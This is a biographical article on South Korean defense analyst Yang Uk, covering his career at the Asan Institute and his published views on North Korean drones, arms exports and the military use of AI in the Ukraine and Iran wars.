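# The career and public views of Yang Uk, South Korean defense analyst

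## Education and career, from law school to the Asan Institute

Yang Uk (양욱) is a South Korean defense analyst who writes and comments on weapons, North Korea's armed forces, drones and the military use of artificial intelligence. He is a research fellow at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a private foreign policy and security think tank in Seoul, and heads its publication and communications department. Reporters in South Korea and abroad quote him on North Korean missile tests and South Korean arms exports. He has also written on military history, and in 2026 he published a policy paper on drones. Earlier in his career, he founded and ran a private military company and studied North Korea's weapons of mass destruction at a defense forum.

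Most public information about Yang's career before 2022 comes from short biographies published by organizations he works with. The fullest is the Asan Institute's staff profile, *Yang Uk*. Whole sentences from it also appear in *Uk Yang* on 38 North, an American website about North Korea, and in *Yang Uk* on the site of CSDS, a security research center at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. All three probably come from one text that Yang or Asan supplied, so they don't independently confirm one another. None of them gives a year for any event in his career.

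### Degrees

Yang's first degree was in law, at Seoul National University. According to his Asan profile, he then moved to military studies at Korea National Defense University (KNDU), the defense ministry's graduate school for officers and civilian officials. He took a master's degree there in national defense strategy and a doctorate in military science, specializing in military strategy. The doctorate came from KNDU's graduate school of defense management (국방관리대학원), according to the Asan Institute's 2025 Korean brochure. A speaker's biography for the Asan Plenum, the institute's main annual conference, lists both KNDU degrees as military strategy, which looks like a looser description of the same two degrees.

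None of these biographies gives the dates of his three degrees or the title of his doctoral thesis. He held the doctorate by October 2023, when an Asan brochure listed it beside his name. It is unclear how much earlier he finished it, or whether he studied at KNDU while running his company or only after leaving it.

### IntelEdge and KODEF

Yang was the founder and chief executive of IntelEdge Inc. (인텔엣지주식회사). Asan, 38 North and CSDS all call it "one of the first private military companies in Korea". That is hard to check because they don't give its founding year or name any other early firm for comparison. They also don't say what IntelEdge sold, who its customers were or how many people worked there.

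The only clue to the dates is the same biographies' statement that Yang has been active in the defense industry and in private military enterprises "for over 20 years". An older version of the profile, which the Asan Institute had online in June 2024, already contained the phrase. Taken literally, it would put the start of his work in the field in 2004 or earlier. But the phrase covers the defense industry as well as private military firms, and it may also count years after he left IntelEdge, so it cannot be used to date the company. The biographies agree that after leaving the firm he turned to commenting on military affairs in the press and on television.

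Yang also worked at the Korea Defense and Security Forum (KODEF, 한국국방안보포럼), a South Korean body that holds seminars and conducts research on defense. He analyzed North Korea's military strategy and WMD programs and directed the forum's WMD center, listed in his Asan profile as the "WMD Monitoring Center". His KODEF title appears in English as "senior research fellow". In the Korean profile printed under Asan's entry for the South China Morning Post's *Is Vietnam warming to Nato-style weaponry?* (2024), it is 연구위원, which Asan translates as "research fellow" for its own staff. The difference may only reflect a translator's choice, but the Korean title is safer to rely on.

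*천안함 폭침 이후 북한 군사도발 양상과 전망* (Kim, 2014) is one piece of outside evidence of the forum's work. The paper covers North Korean military provocations after the March 2010 sinking of the South Korean corvette Cheonan, which killed 46 of the 104 crew. Kim, a retired vice admiral who had led the navy's operations command, first presented it on March 20, 2014, at a seminar that KODEF hosted with KIMS, a maritime strategy institute. KODEF was therefore active by early 2014 on a subject close to Yang's. The seminar does not show when Yang held his post there, and Asan now lists the post as a former one without giving start or end dates.

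### The Asan Institute

Chung Mong-joon, a seven-term member of South Korea's National Assembly and former chairman of the conservative Grand National Party, founded the Asan Institute on February 11, 2008. Asan was the pen name of his father, Chung Ju-yung, who founded the Hyundai group. In its 2025 brochure, the institute describes itself as independent and non-partisan.

Yang joined the Asan Institute between September 2020 and March 2022. The staff list in the institute's September 2020 brochure does not include him (Asan Institute, 2020), but by March 28, 2022, its press pages were recording his appearances in the news. The entry for that day is JoongAng Ilbo's *北朝鮮「火星17型発射した」とするが…韓国軍当局は火星15型と推定* (2022), a Japanese-language article about the launch of a missile that North Korea claimed was a Hwasong-17 but the South Korean military believed was a Hwasong-15. The Asan profile gives no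 starting date.

Yang filled a gap at the institute, where nobody on the staff in 2020 listed weapon systems as a field. Asan was already holding workshops on military affairs that year with the South Korean army and with the United Nations Command, the US-led command that oversees the Korean armistice. Asan's acting president, Choi Kang, counted North Korean military affairs and arms control among his specialties, and another fellow worked on nuclear policy. In its October 2023 brochure, the Asan Institute (2023) listed Yang's fields as military strategies, international conflicts and weapon system analysis. By October 2024 it had added defense policies.

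Asan has four grades of fellow: associate research fellow (부연구위원), research fellow (연구위원), senior research fellow (선임연구위원) and principal fellow (수석연구위원). Yang held the lowest grade in 2022. He signed as an associate research fellow in April, in *골리앗과 다윗의 싸움, 우크라이나-러시아 전쟁의 교훈*, an article on the lessons of Russia's invasion of Ukraine; in June, in *우크라이나 전쟁, 한반도 안보에 교훈*, on what the war meant for Korean security; and on December 14, in *미래 방산시장을 준비해야*, on the future arms market.

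Yang was promoted to research fellow between mid-December 2022 and mid-June 2023, probably before the end of May. The byline of his June 12, 2023 article, *한국형 핵전략과 强軍 복원 시급하다*, which calls for a South Korean nuclear strategy and a stronger military, lists him as a "research fellow". Asia Business Daily's *North Korea May Conduct Normal Angle Launch Test of ICBM-Class Missile*, a report of a May 31 radio interview, had already used that job title, though a newspaper is weaker evidence for an exact grade than the institute's own byline.

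He has stayed at that grade since. Asia Business Daily's *Institute for Far Eastern Studies at Kyungnam University Holds 11th Samcheong Forum*, an October 2024 report that spells his name Yang Wook, describes him as a research fellow at Asan's Center for Foreign Policy and National Security. Asan's staff page still listed him as a research fellow there in June 2026, one of five fellows in the center. Yang works on weapons, Shim Sangmin and Shin Sohyun are international lawyers, Kim Saeme studies relations with Europe, and the director, Cha Du Hyeogn, works on North Korean politics and military affairs and on the alliance with the United States.

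Yang later took a second job at Asan, as director of its publication and communications department. Choi Hyeonjung, who researches climate change and sustainable development, was director in October 2023, and Lee Jaehyon, a specialist on Southeast Asia, held the post in October 2024. Yang had taken over by July 2025, when Asan's press entry for The Korea Times' *NK tests missiles in response to allied drill, Israel-Iran conflict* (2024) listed the department as one of his two affiliations. The 2025 brochure names him as director, with a staff of five including an intern. The department's Korean name is 출판홍보실, in which 홍보 means publicity or public relations.

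The brochure does not specify the director's duties. Asan's publications include short issue briefs, longer reports, books, conference proceedings, an English-language online journal and a yearly forecast of international security. The post does not seem to require military expertise, given who held it before. Another Asan researcher, the China specialist Lee Dong Gyu, runs its external relations department alongside his research.

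### Teaching and advisory work

Yang is also an adjunct professor at the Graduate School of National Defense Strategy of Hannam University, a private university in Daejeon, and teaches at the Korea Military Academy, which trains army officers. The English biographies give his subjects as "military revolution and modern conflicts", but the terms in the Korean profile, 군사혁신론 and 현대전쟁연구, are closer to "theory of military innovation" and "studies in modern war". The first subject covers how new technology, organization and doctrine change the way armies fight, which he also discusses in his articles on Ukraine and on drones. The biographies do not state when he began teaching at either school.

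He has also sat on policy advisory committees, through which South Korean ministries and military services get advice from outside experts. His biographies differ in their accounts of this committee work.

| Biography | Armed forces and commands | Ministries and offices |
|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute (Plenum) and 38 North | Army, Navy, Air Force | Interior and Safety |
| Asan Institute (staff profile, main text) and CSDS | Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Joint Chiefs of Staff | National Defense, Office of National Security |
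| Asan Institute (staff profile, list of posts) | Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Joint Chiefs of Staff, Combined Forces Command | National Defense, Foreign Affairs, Interior and Safety, Office of National Security |
| Korean profile on the South China Morning Post entry | Army, Navy, Air Force, Joint Chiefs of Staff | National Defense, Office of National Security, arms procurement agency |

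Only the three main services appear in every version. The Office of National Security, part of the president's office and the most senior of the civilian bodies, is missing from the shorter lists. The Combined Forces Command, the joint command of South Korean and American troops, appears only in the list of posts. The arms procurement agency (방사청) appears only in Korean.

The lists differ partly because the short one is older. Asan still had it in its own profile of Yang in June 2024 and later replaced it with the longer one. Yang may have gained seats in the meantime, or Asan may have added older ones that it had left out. It is also unclear which seats he still holds. The list of posts marks his jobs at IntelEdge and KODEF as "former" but not his committee seats, while the running text says more vaguely that he "has been an active member". He appears to have advised the three main services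 and, according to the later profiles, the defense ministry, the Joint Chiefs and the president's security office, but the years are unknown.

### Terms in his writing on weapons

Four terms recur in Yang's later work. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Yang also calls it a "suicide drone" (자폭 드론), as in *北의 핵·재래식 무기 결합 대비 급하다* (2026), where he expects North Korea to use cheap ones to wear down the South's air defenses before its missiles strike. BizHankook's *ADD and LIG Nex1 Unveil First AI Swarm Drone* describes a South Korean system under development, Air Sword, which uses AI-based swarms of loitering munitions and comes from the state Agency for Defense Development and the arms maker LIG Nex1. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap drone whose pilot steers it through its onboard camera. Carrying explosives,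 it can do much the same job as a loitering munition, but a person normally guides it to the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person deciding each attack. Only some loitering munitions are autonomous. Yang was already writing about "AI-based autonomous weapons" (AI 기반 자율무기) in December 2022. Manned–unmanned teaming (유무인 복합) means operating crewed and uncrewed systems together, as when a fighter pilot directs several drones flying alongside. The drones may be remotely controlled or carry out parts of the mission on their own. Samil PwC's defense industry report, *사람 없는 전장, 기술이 싸우는 미래* (2025), has a section on such teaming and the wider move to uncrewed weapons.

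## Media commentary and first writing on military AI, up to 2024

### Commentary in the press and on radio

Yang's biographies don't name any newspaper or program from the years before he joined Asan. The dated examples of his commentary begin in 2022, and most are about North Korean weapons. Asan's press pages list the outlet, date and headline of each appearance, but not his remarks. They include a Japanese-language JoongAng Ilbo report of April 29, 2022, on an American brigade's tunnel training in South Korea. The 2023 entries include a Chunichi Shimbun report of May 30 on North Korea's notice of a satellite launch, and Al Jazeera's *Pyongyang & Seoul are marking the 70th anniversary*, on the end of the fighting in the Korean War. The 2024 entries include an April article in The Korea Times on tests of a cruise missile warhead and an anti-aircraft missile, and a May article in the South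 China Morning Post on Vietnam's interest in South Korea's K9 howitzer.

On May 31, 2023, the morning North Korea launched what it called a satellite launcher, Yang said on SBS Radio's *Kim Taehyun's Political Show* that the launch was in effect a test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at a normal angle, Asia Business Daily reported. North Korea had until then fired its ICBMs steeply upward, so that they came down before reaching Japan. A satellite launch uses nearly the same technology and let North Korea try something closer to the flatter path of a real attack. However, a satellite launcher does not bring a warhead back through the atmosphere, so it cannot test whether one would survive reentry.

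In the same interview, Yang criticized the alert telling people in Seoul to prepare to evacuate. He thought the authorities were right to send a warning quickly, but should have told people that a rocket had been launched, which way it was heading and what to do.

He returned to the program on September 26, 2023, to discuss North Korea's arms trade with Russia. In The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Attacks President Yoon Unable to Deny Arms Deal with Russia*, he dated the first reports of ammunition sales to the autumn of 2022 and said North Korean ammunition had turned up in Ukraine in the summer of 2023. He worried most that missiles would follow, which he said would be "a real disaster" for the United Nations sanctions. He also expected President Vladimir Putin to visit North Korea.

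Putin signed a defense agreement with Kim Jong Un in Pyongyang in June 2024. That August, Yang wrote in the newspaper Segye Ilbo that Russia had begun firing North Korean KN-23 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in late 2023 and had used up a first batch of 50 in about three months.

His best-documented comments on drones appear in an August 26 article in The Washington Times (2024) about North Korean tests of suicide drones. He called what North Korea was doing "a clever tactic" and said, "They are operating exactly in the blank spot in our air-defense system." "They" probably refers to drones, since the quotation appears in a passage about them, but he may have meant the trash-filled balloons that North Korea had been floating over the border for months. The sentence just before the quotation compares the difficulty of shooting down the two, and the present tense suits the balloons better because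 the only drone intrusion in the article dates from December 2022. The gap he describes would apply to both, since radars built to find aircraft and missiles do poorly against small, slow objects.

His other quotations in the article are consistent with drones being the subject. He said South Korea could put up a "wall of fire" with the rotary cannons on Seoul's high-rises in wartime, but not in peacetime, because falling rounds and debris might hit people below. He also said North Korea could build airframes but was short of sensors, communications and battlefield surveillance.

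At a Kyungnam University forum on October 8, 2024, which Asia Business Daily covered, Yang compared the two Koreas' defense industries and described the North's as a key means of keeping Kim's regime in power.

### Books and reports

Yang's biographies credit him with writing on weapon systems and military history but list no titles. He co-wrote *안보환경 변화를 고려한 한국 특수작전부대 발전 방안*, a July 2025 Asan Report on developing South Korea's special operations forces, with Lieutenant Colonel Kim Seong-su and Cha Du Hyeogn. Kim, the first author, did most of the research. He spent the second half of 2023 at the institute under an exchange program with the army. Yang and Cha added their views, but the report does not show how much of it is Yang's.

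The short articles he writes for newspapers and magazines are a better guide to his thinking. Asan reposts them with a note that they do not represent its official opinion.

### Networks, manpower and exports in 2022

Yang was writing about drones and AI by April 2022, less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In an article for the magazine Monthly JoongAng, he argued that a weaker army had held off a stronger one through "decision-centric warfare" (결심중심전), in which the side that turns information into decisions and action faster can overwhelm an opponent that has more or better weapons. In his view, the winning army sees, decides and strikes first, a sequence he returns to in his later work on drones.

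He drew his evidence from the first weeks of the war. When Russian attacks cut Ukraine's communications, Starlink satellites put the country back online within ten hours. Volunteer units used the connection to share battlefield information. A civilian drone club became a reconnaissance unit, Aerorozvidka, which located Russian columns by day and hunted tanks with improvised bombs at night. Russian soldiers talked over unencrypted Chinese civilian radios, and the Ukrainians listened in and set ambushes.

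Some of his other evidence is weaker. He wrote that the hacker collective Anonymous had broken into Russia's satellite navigation system and reduced Russian command to a primitive state, and that 280 of the first 300 Javelin anti-tank missiles had destroyed armored vehicles. He gave no source for either claim, and both fit Ukraine's account of the war at the time. His argument doesn't depend on them, because the examples of Starlink, the drone club and the intercepted radios support it.

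He concluded that South Korea first had to bring its military communications up to the standard of 5G mobile networks and connect every fighter. Without such a network, AI and "drone-bots" (the South Korean army's term for its drones and ground robots) would be useless.

In his October article for the magazine Economy Chosun, *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야*, Yang (2022) made manpower his main reason for military AI. He reviewed two decades of defense reform. President Roh Moo-hyun's government had drawn up Defense Reform 2020 because it expected the number of young men to fall sharply around 2020. It planned to cut the armed forces from 690,000 in 2000 to about 500,000, with fewer corps and divisions but more firepower in each unit. Advanced weapons were meant to make up for the missing soldiers, but they were slow to arrive because a new weapon takes about ten years to reach the troops.

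Yang sharply criticized the government of Moon Jae-in (2017–2022). It had continued the cuts and published many "visions" of future war, but in his view it never identified the enemy. He also faulted it for suspending large exercises with the United States and failing to respond properly to North Korean missile tests. He was much more favorable toward Defense Innovation 4.0, the plan of Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol. The plan put AI, manned–unmanned teaming and a joint command network at the center of military policy.

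The defense ministry's roadmap, as Yang described it, would introduce AI in three stages:

| Stage | Period | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Early autonomy | By 2023 | Analyze images and other intelligence in surveillance systems |
| Semi-autonomy | By 2027 | Recognize and judge situations in uncrewed combat vehicles and boats |
| Full autonomy | From 2028 | Make decisions as well as recognize and judge |

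The last stage could produce fully autonomous weapons, but Yang did not discuss what "decision" would include, or whether a person would still have to approve an attack. His doubts were about politics and infrastructure. South Korea changes presidents every five years, and a plan that belongs to one government tends to be dropped when that government leaves office. He thought this one could survive because Moon's government had also expected the population to drop in the 2040s and had begun planning a mixed force. So he thought Yoon's government should set targets it could meet in office and prove that the direction was right.

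He also repeated his point from April that AI and uncrewed systems need reliable, high-capacity networks, this time applying it to the alliance with the United States. The United States was building Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. He wanted South Korea to join quickly so that the two armies could go beyond working together and stand in for each other.

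By December, Yang was also linking the shortage of soldiers to the arms industry. In the Seoul Economic Daily, he attributed South Korea's success in selling tanks and howitzers partly to the size of its army. With 520,000 troops, compared with about 150,000 in Britain and 200,000 in France, the army buys enough equipment for South Korean factories to reach economies of scale that European producers cannot match. But he expected the yearly supply of conscripts to fall from about 280,000 to about 130,000 by around 2038, and thought even a force of 350,000 would be hard to maintain with conscription in the 2040s.

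A smaller army would buy fewer tanks and have fewer people to crew them. Yang therefore expected AI and uncrewed systems to become the main weapons, with many older designs converted to run without crews. He also expected foreign demand to drop once the war in Ukraine ended and Russia's forces had shrunk, so South Korea needed its next generation of exports ready by then. He wrote that even the United States had not yet worked out how to make AI and uncrewed weapons fight as one force. If South Korea found an answer because it had to, other countries would copy it, as they had copied the American military after the 1991 Gulf War.

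The forecast about conscripts is the strongest part of this argument, since all the men who will turn 20 in 2038 had already been born when Yang wrote. The forecast about exports is much less certain. He gave no estimate of the market for autonomous weapons and named no South Korean product that might sell in it. The summary above the article describes the age of AI-based autonomous weapons as "just around the corner" (코앞으로), but the text gives no date. The Gulf War comparison is also weak, because other armies copied the United States after it had won a war with its new weapons, and South Korea had no such record.

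### Nuclear weapons in 2023

Yang's next prominent article, *Is South Korea Going Nuclear?* (38 North, 2023), was about nuclear weapons rather than AI. He argued that South Korea was not going nuclear "today or tomorrow", as long as American extended deterrence held and adapted. Extended deterrence is the US promise to defend an ally with all its forces, including nuclear weapons. He wrote that South Korea would build its own bomb only if the United States strongly supported the step or the alliance broke down. Otherwise, he saw no defensible reason to go against international nonproliferation rules.

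Much of the article explains why so many South Koreans wanted a bomb anyway. In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law allowing preemptive use of nuclear weapons, and it launched more than 90 missiles that year. In a Hankook Ilbo poll from January 2023, 66.8% of respondents supported a South Korean bomb and 31.8% opposed it. In the same poll, 36.7% believed the United States would intervene in a war between the Koreas, while 53.6% thought it would decide according to its own interests.

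President Yoon had said that month that South Korea might host American tactical nuclear weapons or build its own. Yang translated the remarks himself and argued that the media had overstated them, because Yoon went on to stress joint planning with the United States. Yang read the remarks mainly as pressure on Washington to give Seoul a part in that planning, but he noted that no earlier president had dared to mention these options.

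Yang opposed a South Korean bomb but left some room to support one later. He wrote that China might have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and that the United States might then need help maintaining even a minimum nuclear deterrent in the region. In that case, he wrote, a South Korean bomb "could be beneficial". He did not weigh this against the likely consequences, such as sanctions or a Chinese response.

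The article mentions drones only briefly, as one more North Korean provocation. In December 2022, North Korean drones had flown over the Seoul area and returned home. South Korea responded by sending its own drones, which Yang presented as the restrained response of a country that keeps to international rules. That description is too generous, because the United Nations Command investigated and concluded in January 2023 that both sides had violated the armistice. 38 North's *How to Respond to the New North Korean Threat From UAVs* (2023) noted this finding and described the North Korean drones as simple and of little direct danger, though they had exposed holes in the South's air defenses.

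Yang's newspaper articles that year also dealt mainly with the nuclear threat. On February 22 Yang, by then a research fellow, called for a defense strategy that prepared for nuclear war and mocked the North for taking more than nine hours to launch an ICBM in a supposedly surprise exercise. In June Yang rated Yoon's national security strategy the best-constructed since Roh's time. His articles from 2022 and 2023 consistently favor Yoon's defense policy over Moon's.

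### Drones as a North Korean threat in 2024

Drones became central to Yang's account of North Korea in August 2024, when he wrote in Segye Ilbo about a new short-range missile and two new suicide drones. North Korea said the missile, the Hwasong-11Ra, could carry a tactical nuclear warhead, and had announced 250 launch vehicles for it near the border. Yang called the drones "even more serious". The smaller one had an estimated range of up to 100 km and resembled Russia's Lancet-3. The larger one could fly more than 1,000 km and looked like an improved version of Iran's Shahed-136. He suspected Russian help, but his only evidence was the resemblance.

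This is compatible with his comment to The Washington Times three days earlier that the North lacked sensors and surveillance, though it sounds more alarmed. A long-range drone can fly to the coordinates of an airfield or power station without anyone watching the target, but hitting moving troops requires the reconnaissance that he thought North Korea did not have.

He also suspected that North Korean instructors were already with Russian forces and predicted that the North would get more chances to join the war as it went on. By December 2024, about 11,000 North Korean soldiers had gone to Russia, and some were fighting in the Kursk region. In the JoongAng Ilbo of December 27, Yang described Ukrainian videos of men thought to be North Koreans staring up at drones in fear or falling in the snow. He compared their shock to that of an army that had prepared for war with arrows and now faced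 muskets.

His argument centered on the price and number of drones. An FPV drone costing about $500, or 750,000 won, could destroy a tank worth more than 5 billion won, over 6,600 times as much. Ukraine was issuing drones to platoons and squads, and more than 200 companies were making them. He gave two production figures, over 20,000 a month and 1.5 million in the first three quarters of 2024. The second averages nearly 170,000 a month, so the first must come from an earlier stage of the war. He also wrote that Ukraine had almost no navy but had used naval drones to damage 30% of the strength of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

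Yang said North Korean troops were "learning" drone warfare by suffering terrible losses. This was still an inference, since the videos showed soldiers who did not know how to protect themselves, and he had no evidence yet that their commanders had changed training or tactics as a result. But the North now had combat experience as well as new drones, and he thought the South was moving too slowly.

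South Korea fielded its first domestically made drone, the Songgolmae, in 2000 but had since been slow to modernize. Its drone industry was weak and relied heavily on China for basic materials, parts and equipment. Yang wanted fewer drone swarm shows at public events and more drones usable in combat. With fewer soldiers available, he saw manned–unmanned teaming as unavoidable, though he did not consider drones a cure-all.

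Manpower therefore remained part of his case from 2022 to 2024, and his interest in fast decisions predated both the manpower and export arguments. His views of North Korea and of South Korean industry changed more. In 2022 he had written about uncrewed weapons as something South Korea would build and sell, and hardly mentioned the North using them. Two years later, North Korea was displaying suicide drones, and Ukrainian drones were killing its soldiers. AI had also become less prominent in his argument. In the December 2024 article, he mentions it only once, when discussing an American plan to buy thousands of cheap AI drones, and he does not mention the ministry's three-stage roadmap. Yang was now more concerned with whether South Korea could make enough simple drones without Chinese parts, and production is again a main theme of Yang (2026), in *South Korea's Drone Security*.

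## Arguments on AI, drones and arms policy, 2025 to 2026

### Arms exports and cyberattacks in 2025

In 2022 Yang wrote about arms exports mainly as a market to prepare for, but by August 2025 he was warning against judging them by sales figures. President Lee Jae-myung's government had set a goal of making South Korea one of the world's top four arms powers. Yang (2025) objected in *K-방산, 이대로 괜찮은가* that the arms trade depends on trust between states, because a country buying weapons is trusting the seller with its survival.

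One of his examples was Vietnam, which had agreed to buy the K9 howitzer a year after discussing military technology with North Korea. It was South Korea's first arms sale to a communist country. Yang feared that K9 technology could reach the North, though he had no evidence of a leak. His other example was Ukraine. Seoul refused to sell it lethal weapons, yet must have allowed Poland to hand over Krab howitzers, which have a K9 chassis. The refusal also made Poland wonder whether South Korea would keep supplying it in a war with Russia. Yang proposed sorting countries into levels and selling only to those above a certain level, so that buyers would know whether they qualified. He did not suggest criteria for the levels.

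In November, Yang (2025) wrote about the theft of weapons technology in *K 방산에 사이버공격 급증…한국군은 안녕한가*. He said North Korea had taken about 40,000 documents from large South Korean arms companies between 2014 and 2016. He also said cyberattacks on the military were increasing every year, but his own figures show a fall from 12,678 in 2020 to 9,048 in 2022, then a rise to 14,419 in 2024, with 12,368 in the first eight months of 2025.

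Yang suspected that hacking had helped North Korea develop two drones, the Saetbyol-4 and Saetbyol-9, because they look like the American Global Hawk and Reaper. The resemblance is weak evidence, since anyone can copy an aircraft's shape from photographs. Yang acknowledged that the drones' real performance was unknown. He wanted South Korea to learn from Israel, where the domestic security agency leads cyber defense together with public bodies and private companies.

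### Decision speed and the Iran war

The war between the United States and Iran began on February 28, 2026. In an article for Economy Chosun, which Asan posted on May 18, Yang wrote that it was probably the first real case of AI changing the structure of war. In his account, the United States disabled Iran's military quickly and without a large ground force by linking AI-based surveillance, satellites, drones and precision weapons in one network. He wrote that AI shortened the work of analyzing intelligence, identifying targets and deciding which to hit first, and that "edge AI", which processes data where a sensor collects it, brought this work close to real time. He concluded that advantage had moved from platforms such as tanks, aircraft and ships to the speed of decisions.

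He also concluded that software had become part of the weapon, because an update could immediately improve a drone's ability to find targets or evade jamming. This made data centers and communications networks military assets and targets. He added that both sides were using up hundreds of drones a day as ordinary firepower, like ammunition, which made cheap mass production more important than protecting a few expensive platforms.

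The war is a difficult test of the claim about speed. In Ukraine, Yang's example in 2022, the weaker side held out, so better use of information was a plausible explanation. In 2026 the side that decided faster also had far more aircraft, satellites and precision weapons. Yang did not estimate how much time AI had saved or separate its effect from that advantage. Iran also kept fighting back. In his paper on drones later that month, Yang wrote that American and allied defenses had intercepted at least 3,000 Iranian drones and almost 1,000 missiles. In June he wrote that Iran had destroyed an American E-3 early-warning aircraft with drones.

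In the Iran article, Yang also describes a "paradox of speed" (속도의 역설). The more AI takes part in decisions, the less time people have to intervene, and two automated systems can begin reacting to each other. He argues that human hesitation used to work as a kind of safety device and that this delay is disappearing. He writes that AI-based detection and automated responses around the Strait of Hormuz have repeatedly raised the risk of a local clash spreading, but he describes no particular incident. In his view, deterrence will depend on controlling the speed of AI as well as on the number and power of weapons.

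A second danger is deception. An attacker may paralyze a force without firing a missile by fooling sensors, corrupting data or distorting an algorithm. Yang wrote that GPS jamming and false data were widely used during the war.

He made five recommendations for South Korea:

1. Rebuild command and control around AI.
2. Acquire large numbers of cheap drones and other uncrewed systems.
3. Treat shared data stores and cloud-based AI infrastructure as strategic assets.
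4. Connect private AI companies with the military.
5. Develop ways to control AI and manage its speed as part of a new deterrence strategy.

The first and last recommendations conflict, though they could be compatible if they applied to different decisions. For example, AI might sort sensor data and suggest targets as fast as it can, while an officer still approves each attack. But Yang does not say which decisions should stay slow, who should be able to stop the system, or whether rival states should agree on limits. His main argument also implies that restraint is a disadvantage. If the faster side wins, each side has a reason to remove its own delays and little reason to trust the other to keep theirs.

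Yang treats corrupted data and excessive speed as separate risks, but corrupted data is a strong reason to worry about speed. An officer with a few minutes can check a suspicious radar track against another source, while a system that responds within seconds may act on a deliberately false track before anyone notices.

In an exercise on October 14, 2026, the South Korean army demonstrated one way to keep a person in charge of an attack. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) reports that drones sent live video to a command post, an AI system recommended weapons, and a battalion commander made the final decision. A mortar then fired and three suicide drones attacked. The exercise had a simulated enemy and a planned sequence, so it provides little evidence of how carefully a commander could review recommendations with hundreds of drones approaching.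 The army also wants one soldier to operate several machines, which would leave less attention for each.

### The drone security paper

Yang's longest argument about drones is an Asan issue brief dated May 27, 2026, nine days after the Iran article. An English summary followed on July 3. Yang defines "drone security" (드론 안보) as a national ability to maintain and repair the detect–decide–strike cycle despite losses and disruption. It depends on drones and defenses against them, production and supply chains, data and communications networks, and command systems with AI support. Yang treats slow decisions as a weakness throughout the brief and does not return to the paradox of speed.

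By Yang's figures, Ukraine obtained 800,000 drones in 2023, 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and aimed for about 8 million in 2026. Constant surveillance and immediate strikes have created a zone 10 to 20 km deep where almost anything that moves is in danger. He concludes that production and the ability to replace losses now matter more than the quality of any one weapon.

His cost comparison comes from a 2025 conference paper by Laviniu Bojor and colleagues:

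| Attacking weapon | Cost | Target or weapon it is compared with | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $1,000 | Tank | $5,000,000 | 5,000:1 |
| FPV drone | $1,000 | Armored vehicle | $1,500,000 | 1,500:1 |
| Shahed-136 | $30,000 | Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | $4,000,000 | 133:1 |
| Lancet | $35,000 | M777 howitzer | $3,000,000 | 86:1 |
| Terra A1 interceptor drone | $3,000 | Shahed-136 | $30,000 | 10:1 |

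The ratios compare the cost of one weapon with the cost of one target, as if every drone succeeded, but many fail. Even if only one FPV drone in twenty destroyed its tank, the attacker would spend $20,000 on drones per tank, and the ratio would still be 250:1.

The $4 million in the Patriot comparison is the price of the defender's missile, so the ratio applies only if the defender fires a Patriot at a Shahed. In the table's last row, the defender spends a tenth of what the attacker spent. In the English summary, which leaves out the table, Yang says the economics of drone warfare "fundamentally favor the attacker". His figures support the narrower conclusion that the economics favor the attacker until the defender has enough cheap interceptors.

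The damage Yang describes goes beyond cost. Defenders have to detect and identify even the drones they shoot down, and decide how to respond. Hundreds of drones arriving at low altitude from different directions can slow a command system without hitting anything important.

### North Korea's attack sequence and its AI claims

Yang thinks North Korea has learned these lessons faster than almost anyone. His main evidence is an exercise in March 2026, which the North Korean party newspaper Rodong Sinmun reported on March 20. The attack had three stages:

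1. Suicide drones struck first, both finding and attacking targets.
2. Anti-tank missiles hit what remained.
3. Tanks broke through.

Traditionally, artillery would have opened such an attack, with tanks leading the advance. In the new sequence, cheap drones do most of the early damage, more expensive missiles hit the targets that survive, and tanks come last. Yang calls this a "North Korean drone kill chain". The new Chonma-20 tank fits his reading because it has thicker armor on top, where drones strike, and no longer carries an anti-tank missile launcher.

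A staged exercise reported by state media is evidence of what North Korea wants its army to do, or wants others to believe it can do, but not that the sequence would work against jamming and return fire. IANS's *South Korea launches new drone headquarters to bolster unmanned capabilities* (2026) provides some later evidence of the same intention. It mentions North Korean tests in late October that simulated mass drone strikes on mock South Korean guard posts and American tanks. Guard posts were among the first targets Yang had listed in May.

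Yang expects that in a war North Korea would use thousands of FPV drones and short-range loitering munitions along the border. They would cut off reinforcements, supplies and medical evacuation until the South's front line collapsed and North Korean tanks moved through the gaps. He says less about how those tanks would survive. South Korean drones could threaten them too, and in his own account of Ukraine, the zone of constant surveillance is dangerous for anything that moves, on either side.

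Farther south, North Korea would send hundreds of long-range drones and large rockets in repeated waves. Once South Korea had used up its Patriot PAC-3 and domestically made Cheongung-II interceptors, the North would fire its scarcer ballistic and cruise missiles at command centers and at air bases such as Osan, Cheongju and Gunsan. Yang expects the defense to have some success at first but to run short of interceptors over several weeks.

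Iran's combined use of drones and missiles makes this plausible. But Yang gives no figures for South Korea's interceptor stocks, how quickly it could replace them, or how many drones the North could launch each day. Without those figures, it is impossible to estimate when South Korea would run out of interceptors. That also depends on how many drones it could stop with guns, jammers and cheap interceptors, saving its interceptor missiles for incoming missiles.

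Yang writes that North Korea could make hundreds of thousands or even millions of suicide drones a year if it applied what it learned in Ukraine. He points to more than 10,000 North Koreans reported to be helping Russia make drones, and to a supply network in which Iran provides designs, China supplies parts, Russia contributes combat experience and North Korea provides labor. This could give North Korea the means to expand production, but it is not evidence of how many drones its own factories make.

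In *Not just nukes*, an October 2025 Korea Daily article, Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, was more doubtful about both the production and the AI. He questioned how many drones North Korea could afford and whether it could get the electronics under sanctions. He also said it was unclear how much AI, rather than human pilots, had controlled the drones in a September test that Kim Jong Un watched, and thought a mixture quite possible. But Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean lawmaker, thought the drones probably had rudimentary AI that could learn the shapes of targets, and Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought an upgrade allowed fully autonomous strikes.

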